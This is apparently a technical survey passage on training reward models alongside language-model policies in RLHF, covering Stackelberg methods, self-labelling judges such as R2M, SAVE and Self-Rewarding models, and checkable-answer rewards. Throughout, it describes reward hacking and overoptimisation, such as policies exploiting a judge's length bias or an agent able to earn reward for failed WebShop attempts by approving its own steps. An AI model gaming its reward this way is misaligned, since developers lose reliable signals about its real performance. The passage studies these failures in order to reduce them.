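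STA-RLHF, a 2024 method by Jacob Makar-Limanov and colleagues, uses the same order as FPO. According to the 2026 survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, it searches for the equilibrium by nested optimisation. Gauthier and colleagues say they add the explicit formula for the steering term and its interpretation as a change to each answer's reward.

In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reversed the order. Their reward model has to predict preferences between behaviours produced by the policy optimal for that same reward model. Its gradient therefore includes how a change in reward changes the optimal policy, and computing this effect requires second derivatives of the policy's objective. They tested the method on simulated robots with simulated teachers and reported that it needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods. In one task, their agent learned to open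 a door by 500,000 steps, while an agent trained with the earlier method PEBBLE got stuck.

Computing those second derivatives is infeasible for a language model with billions of parameters. *SAIL* keeps the reward model as leader but uses DPO's formula to write the reward in terms of the policy, which leaves one model to train. The gradient is the DPO gradient plus a term for how updating the policy changes the answers it samples. With Llama-3-8B, offline DPO had a 39.1% win rate against the dataset's preferred answers. SAIL's win rate was 50.4% when the policy labelled some of its own new answers and 47.2% when a separate reward model labelled them. The main comparison leaves out ordinary online DPO, so much of the gain could come from fresh answers rather than the extra term.

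In both methods, the reward model is the leader, and its objective is to predict the labels on whatever pairs the policy produces. This creates an incentive to make the policy produce pairs that are easier to tell apart, which can improve the objective without making the reward model more accurate on any given pair. *SAIL* treats this as an advantage, because its extra term encourages the policy to sample more diverse answers.

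Other work uses the leader–follower idea with different players. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), both players are policies and there is no reward model. In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the policy leads and a worst-case distribution of preferences follows, which protects the policy from labelling noise. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) adds similar protection to SAIL's objective.

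### Why retraining helped in one simulation and failed in another

The collapse result is compatible with the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, where retraining reduced overoptimisation, because the two experiments differ in almost every choice a developer makes between rounds.

| | Wolf and colleagues, successful runs | Gauthier and colleagues, ten-dimensional collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Policy at the start of a round | The original fine-tuned model | The policy from the previous round |
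| Reward model | A new one each round | The same one, trained further |
| Data for each update | At least 1,000 comparisons | The latest 50 samples |
| Number of rounds | 4 | 4,000 |

Restarting the policy is probably the most important difference. A policy restarted from the original model writes ordinary answers again before it starts to exploit anything, whereas the policy in the one-parameter example never returns to the concise answer. Wolf's runs that continued from the previous policy didn't recover either.

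In both studies, it helped to keep old comparisons in the training data. Pooling the comparisons from every round gave Wolf's group its highest gold scores, and in the other study, keeping the full history nearly removed the collapse in ten dimensions. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) links the choice of data to whether the policy or the reward function leads. The reward function trains on the current policy's data when the policy leads, but when the reward function leads, it trains on the whole history and changes more conservatively. A developer can therefore get some protection from collapse by keeping old comparisons, without computing a steering term.

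That protection depends on a reward model that can represent the difference between good and overrated answers. The 32-unit network apparently could once it had the full history, but the one-parameter model could not, whatever data it had. Wolf's reward models were language models with all layers trainable, though the study didn't test how small they could be before retraining stopped helping. Testing FPO's lookahead form in that set-up against both restarted and continued policies would show whether it adds anything to these simpler precautions.

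## Updating the reward model and the policy together

The loops described so far retrained the reward model in rounds, usually with new labels from people or a gold model. Some recent methods update it at almost every step of policy training without collecting new preference labels. They use the reward model to score the policy's latest answers, convert the scores into preferences, and train the reward model on those preferences. The training data are therefore always on-policy, but the labels repeat any mistake the reward model already makes.

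### What a reward model can learn from its own labels

Labels computed from a reward model's own scores can't add information about people's preferences, by the data processing argument. Training on them can still help, because the model may score an answer well in one wording and badly in another, and averaging several judgements removes some of that noise. Labels from another network may also help if it has learned something useful that the reward model hasn't, but they aren't new evidence about what people want either.

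An error can become entrenched when a judge trains on its own labels. Suppose the judge scores answers as quality + 0.5 × length, while people care only about quality. The policy writes two equally good answers, one of them 2 units longer. The longer one scores 1 point higher, so the judge labels it as preferred and trains on that label with the Bradley–Terry loss. The answers differ only in length, so only the weight on length changes. With a learning rate of 0.25, each update adds 0.5 × σ(−lead) to that weight, where the lead is how many points higher the longer answer currently scores.

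The last column of the table follows a held-out pair in which a person preferred the answer that was 1 unit better and 1 unit shorter.

| Updates | Weight on length | Judge's confidence in its own label | Loss on its own label | Better answer's lead on the held-out pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 73% | 0.31 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 84% | 0.17 | +0.16 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 89% | 0.12 | −0.05 |

The judge keeps improving when measured by its own labels, but after six updates it ranks the human-labelled pair wrongly. Checking the answers against a key would reveal the same error if the longer answer in that pair ended in a wrong number. Training only on confident labels wouldn't help, because this judge is most confident when the two answers differ most in length.

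*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme case, in which the reward is the policy's own log-probability for an answer. If β is 1 and training fits this reward exactly, each round squares the odds between two answers. If a policy starts out giving one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, it gives the first 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This makes the policy more reliable if the first answer is right, but otherwise it repeats the same mistake more often.

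### R2M: reading the policy's hidden states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model an extra input from the policy. Each step of their method, R2M, works as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the training program saves its hidden states, the vectors that its last layer computes for every token.
2. The reward model reads each answer and condenses it into one vector. A small cross-attention module uses this vector to select information from the policy's hidden states. R2M blends the result with the original vector, whose share falls from 100% to a minimum of 60% or 70% during training, and a scoring layer turns the blend into a reward.
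3. The policy trains on these rewards with RLOO or GRPO.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt become a preference pair, and the reward model trains on it. Only the cross-attention module and the scoring layer change, which keeps the step cheap.

The reward model's loss is 70% Bradley–Terry loss and 30% an entropy term, which Huang and colleagues added because answers to the same prompt often got nearly identical scores. The term favours one answer standing out from the rest. They describe it as widening the gaps between scores, but it standardises the scores first, so doubling every gap leaves the term unchanged.

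The chat policies were trained on UltraFeedback prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, and a summariser was trained with a reward model built for summarisation. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for chat and win rates against the dataset's summaries for summarisation, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training | Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Summaries, Pythia-2.8B |
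|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| RLOO, frozen reward model | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| RLOO, reward model first trained further on stored pairs | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| RLOO, scoring layer trained on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| RLOO with R2M, new parts left untrained | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| RLOO with R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The method in the fourth row is the closest to pure self-labelling, since it uses no hidden states. It gained 2.6 points in chat but lost 8.4 on summaries. The self-made labels may not have caused that loss, because further training on stored pairs did almost as badly.

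Adding the hidden states helped in both tasks, and replacing them with random noise cut the chat result to 25.4%. R2M still reached 31.5% without the Bradley–Terry loss, so about half of its gain over the frozen reward model didn't depend on treating the top answer as a winner and the bottom one as a loser. With the smaller policy Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, R2M beat RLOO by 2.9 points.

The hidden states could plausibly add knowledge that the reward model lacks. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, Huang and colleagues found that hidden states in the deep layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct were more similar for two preferred answers, or two rejected ones, than for a preferred and a rejected answer. Meta had already trained that model for chat, so its hidden states may reflect preferences it learned then. Huang and colleagues' theorem offers weaker support because it proves a lower upper limit on R2M's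 error than on an ordinary reward model's, but the error itself may not be lower.

### SAVE: sorting answers against a baseline

Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest is flawed because the two may be equally good. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the policy had to name the topic of a passage about early colour film. Its answers "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography" scored 7.47 and 7.72. Training on that pair would teach the reward model to prefer one correct phrasing to another.

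Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model, a value head that reads only the prompt and predicts the average score of the policy's answers to it. In the example the value was 5.38, so both answers counted as good and SAVE didn't set them against each other. Before policy training starts, the value head learns from 16 scored answers per prompt. Each training step then has four parts:

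1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, and SAVE subtracts the prompt's value from each score.
2. It discards answers too close to the value, then sorts the rest into positive and negative examples. It skips the reward-model update for prompts left with only one kind.
3. The reward model trains to score the positive examples above the value and the negative ones below it. The value head then trains towards the new average score.
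4. The updated reward model scores the same answers again, and the policy trains on the results.

At the start, an answer's score must differ from the value by at least 1.10 points for the filter to keep the answer. This threshold shrinks during training and, with the published settings, reaches zero at step 160 of 320, after which the filter removes nothing.

Wang and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and tested it on six benchmarks. Each cell in the table gives two figures, the first from training with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the policy and the second from training with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. PPE Preference is the benchmark built from people's votes between chatbot answers.

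| Reward model | Average of six benchmarks | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 68.4 |
| Trained further on stored pairs | 76.4 | 68.5 |
| Highest against lowest answer | 76.0, 76.1 | 68.4, 68.3 |
| SAVE | 76.7, 77.3 | 67.5, 68.6 |
| SAVE without the shrinking threshold | 76.5, 76.6 | 67.5, 67.8 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4, 76.5 | 67.9, 67.8 |
| Group's average score instead of the value head | 69.0, 68.6 | 62.4, 60.0 |

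The improvements are small, and part of them appeared even when the policy never changed. With two other reinforcement learning algorithms in place of GRPO, the Qwen3-4B average was 76.8 and 76.5. The largest gain, from 80.0 to 82.3, was on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect small differences in quality regardless of style. On PPE Preference, which tests how well a reward model predicts people's votes, SAVE did slightly worse with one policy and slightly better with the other. The reward model became less influenced by style but no better at predicting votes, which is roughly the result to expect from better use of existing knowledge.

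The last row is surprising because the value head learns to predict the same average that replaced it. A likely explanation is that a group's own average always splits the group, so even if all 16 answers are good, some fall below it and become negative examples. All 16 can fall on the same side of a value learned across many prompts.

Policies trained with SAVE also did a little better. The Qwen3-4B policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 50.0% at the start, 51.7% after GRPO with the frozen reward model and 53.3% with SAVE. A fresh policy trained on the finished SAVE reward model reached 54.2%. Chance could explain differences of this size. Wang and colleagues also ran R2M, which gained 1.1 points over GRPO with Qwen2.5-3B and 0.3 with Qwen3-4B. Huang and colleagues reported a gain of 3.1 points with Qwen2.5-3B, but they used a different reward model, judge and opponent.

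The theory behind SAVE describes an adversarial process in which policy training finds answers that expose the reward model's errors, and reward model training then reduces those errors. The proof assumes that policy training moves towards answers with larger errors. Overoptimisation makes that assumption reasonable, but the reward model's loss contains no true rewards, so exposing an error doesn't ensure that training corrects it. A badly overrated answer has a reward well above the value and therefore becomes a positive example.

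### One model as writer and judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the separate reward model and had the policy judge its own answers in words. They started from Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, a model wrote a justification and a score for each of several ranked human answers, and the researchers kept only those whose scores matched the human ranking. They call the result M1. Each later round had four steps:

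1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer from 0 to 5, adding a point for each of five criteria. It does this three times, and the program averages the scores.
4. The best and worst answers form a preference pair, unless they tie, and DPO on these pairs produces the next model.

M2 was trained on 3,964 such pairs and M3 on another 6,942. With GPT-4 as the judge, M2 won 55.5% of comparisons with M1 and lost 11.7%, and M3 won 47.7% against M2 and lost 12.5%. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate rose from 9.9% for M1 to 15.4% for M2 and 20.4% for M3. These win rates are not corrected for length, and the average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552. Yuan and colleagues found the same trend in their own blind comparison of outputs on 50 prompts, though they were judging their own system.

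Two ablations show that the method depends on including rejected answers and, heavily, on the wording of the judging instructions. Training only on the highest-rated answers didn't help. Before any training on judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when it added up points for five criteria, but on only 26.6% when it chose from a list of quality levels.

The gains were smallest in mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 35.5% for M1 to 31.9% for M3.

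#### Labels from DPO's implicit reward

DICE, the method in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, scores answers with the policy's implicit reward instead of a written verdict. The policy generates 16 answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards form a preference pair. DPO trains the next policy on these pairs, and that policy then generates and scores the answers for another round.

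In the first pairs, winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers. DICE therefore subtracts a penalty for length, set to make winners and losers about equally long. It also mixes in stored pairs from the original DPO training. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round from Zephyr-7B, which started at 12.7%.

| Training data | Without the length penalty | With the length penalty |
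|---|---|---|
| Self-labelled pairs only | 13.3% | 18.9% |
| Half self-labelled, half stored | 15.9% | 19.0% |

The policy's own labels added only 0.6 points when used unchanged. Almost all the improvement depended on the length penalty, which encodes the researchers' knowledge that better answers needn't be longer. The implicit reward lacked this information. After a second round, the full method reached 20.7%, and a version based on Llama-3-8B rose from 18.2% to 27.6% over two rounds.

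### How well the updated judges agree with outside labels

Yuan and colleagues checked their judge against held-out human rankings. Its pairwise agreement was 65.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding human-filtered judging examples raised this to 78.7% for M1, and two rounds of self-rewarding raised it to 80.4% for M2 and 81.7% for M3. The later gain is encouraging because those rounds included no further judging examples, but two other measures did not improve between M2 and M3. Both models matched the complete human ranking 14.3% of the time. The answers that the judge gave full marks were people's first choice in 44.3% of cases for M2 and 43.2% for M3.

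The accuracy of R2M's reward model on 1,024 held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with the other. These gains are larger than SAVE's and too large to be chance. However, UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model rather than people, so the gains show closer agreement with an AI judge.

These tests also left out new answers from the policy being trained. Yuan's rankings covered answers written by people, while R2M and SAVE used stored answers from existing datasets. A judge could improve on all of these tests and still overrate what its policy has just learned to write, as in alignment collapse.

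*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* came closer by testing reward models on 500 pairs of the policy's own answers. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for a public one trained on 555,000 pairs. This reverses the usual ranking, in which implicit reward models generalise worse than explicit ones. But the pairs came from the first round of the paper's method, DICE, where the implicit reward had picked the best and worst answers, so they were probably easier for it than for the other two models. The test also covered only that round, so it doesn't show whether the implicit reward became less accurate later.

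*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* reports no further improvement after three rounds. In the same experiments, a Zephyr policy that judged its own answers in words, as in Yuan's method, scored 15.4% after one round and 14.1% after two. Yuan and colleagues ran only three iterations and expected the effect to saturate.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing over equally good text from elsewhere, is harder to assess. Both answers in a self-labelled pair come from the same policy, so the labels can't show whether the judge has this tendency. Yuan's answers grew longer, and the preferred answers in DICE were long. Both results show a related problem, a preference for longer answers that each round of training can strengthen.

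### Adding evidence from checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final answer. Each check provides new evidence about the policy's latest output, so joint training no longer depends on the reward model's own scores to evaluate the reward model.

PRIME, a 2025 method by Ganqu Cui and colleagues, uses such checks to train an implicit reward model alongside the policy. The log-ratio for an answer is a sum over its tokens,

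β log(π_φ(y)/π_ref(y)) = sum over tokens of β log(π_φ(token)/π_ref(token)),

where π_φ is the language model that serves as the reward model. Training the total to predict whether the answer is correct therefore also gives each token a reward. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) established this and found that adding labels for individual reasoning steps brought no further improvement. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME updates π_φ on each new batch of answers and their correctness labels, then trains the policy on the token rewards and the correctness labels combined.

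PRIME needs labels that mark answers as right or wrong to work. When *The Flip Side of RLHF* applied it to open-ended chat, the Qwen3-4B policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 50.0% to 43.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of simply right or wrong answers in open-ended chat.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in the checking programs. On one benchmark, 96% of the answers that the program Math-Verify accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct answers because it couldn't parse unusual formats. Cooper therefore rewards the policy with a reward model that is given the reference answer, and uses the program only to help retrain that model. For each problem, it picks one of the policy's answers that the program accepts. A second language model rewrites that answer to reach a wrong result, the program confirms that the result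 is wrong, and the reward model trains on the pair.

Hong and colleagues report a 0.54% gain in average accuracy with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and less reward hacking. However, the wrong answers in the pairs are rewrites, so if the policy produces a different kind of wrong answer that scores well, that answer never becomes a negative example.

#### Agents that assess their own progress

An agent that takes many actions usually gets feedback from its environment only on whether the whole task succeeded. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind SAVE), the agent supplies the missing feedback itself. Before each action, it writes a short assessment of its progress, labeled positive, neutral or negative. The assessment guides the next action, and the label can also raise or lower the reward by 0.1.

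In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a task allows up to 15 steps, so an agent that approved of every step could earn 1.5 points for a failed attempt, compared with 1 point for success. Because of this risk, the researchers gave the labels no weight for the first 40 training steps, raised them to full weight by step 50, and lowered them back to zero between steps 70 and 80. The last 20 of the 100 training steps therefore used only the environment's reward.

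The table gives success rates in WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B.

| Use of the agent's own assessments | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO on the environment's reward) | 32.0% |
| To guide actions only | 49.2% |
| To guide actions, and as a reward from the start | 39.7% |
| To guide actions, and as a reward from step 40 onwards | 53.2% |
| To guide actions, and as a reward from step 40 to step 80 | 56.3% |

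Trusting the assessments too early lowered the score by almost 10 points compared with not rewarding them at all. The assessments did improve with training. In a separate test with the policy held fixed, the agent completed more tasks when the guidance came from later checkpoints. The environment, not the agent, determined which tasks counted as complete.
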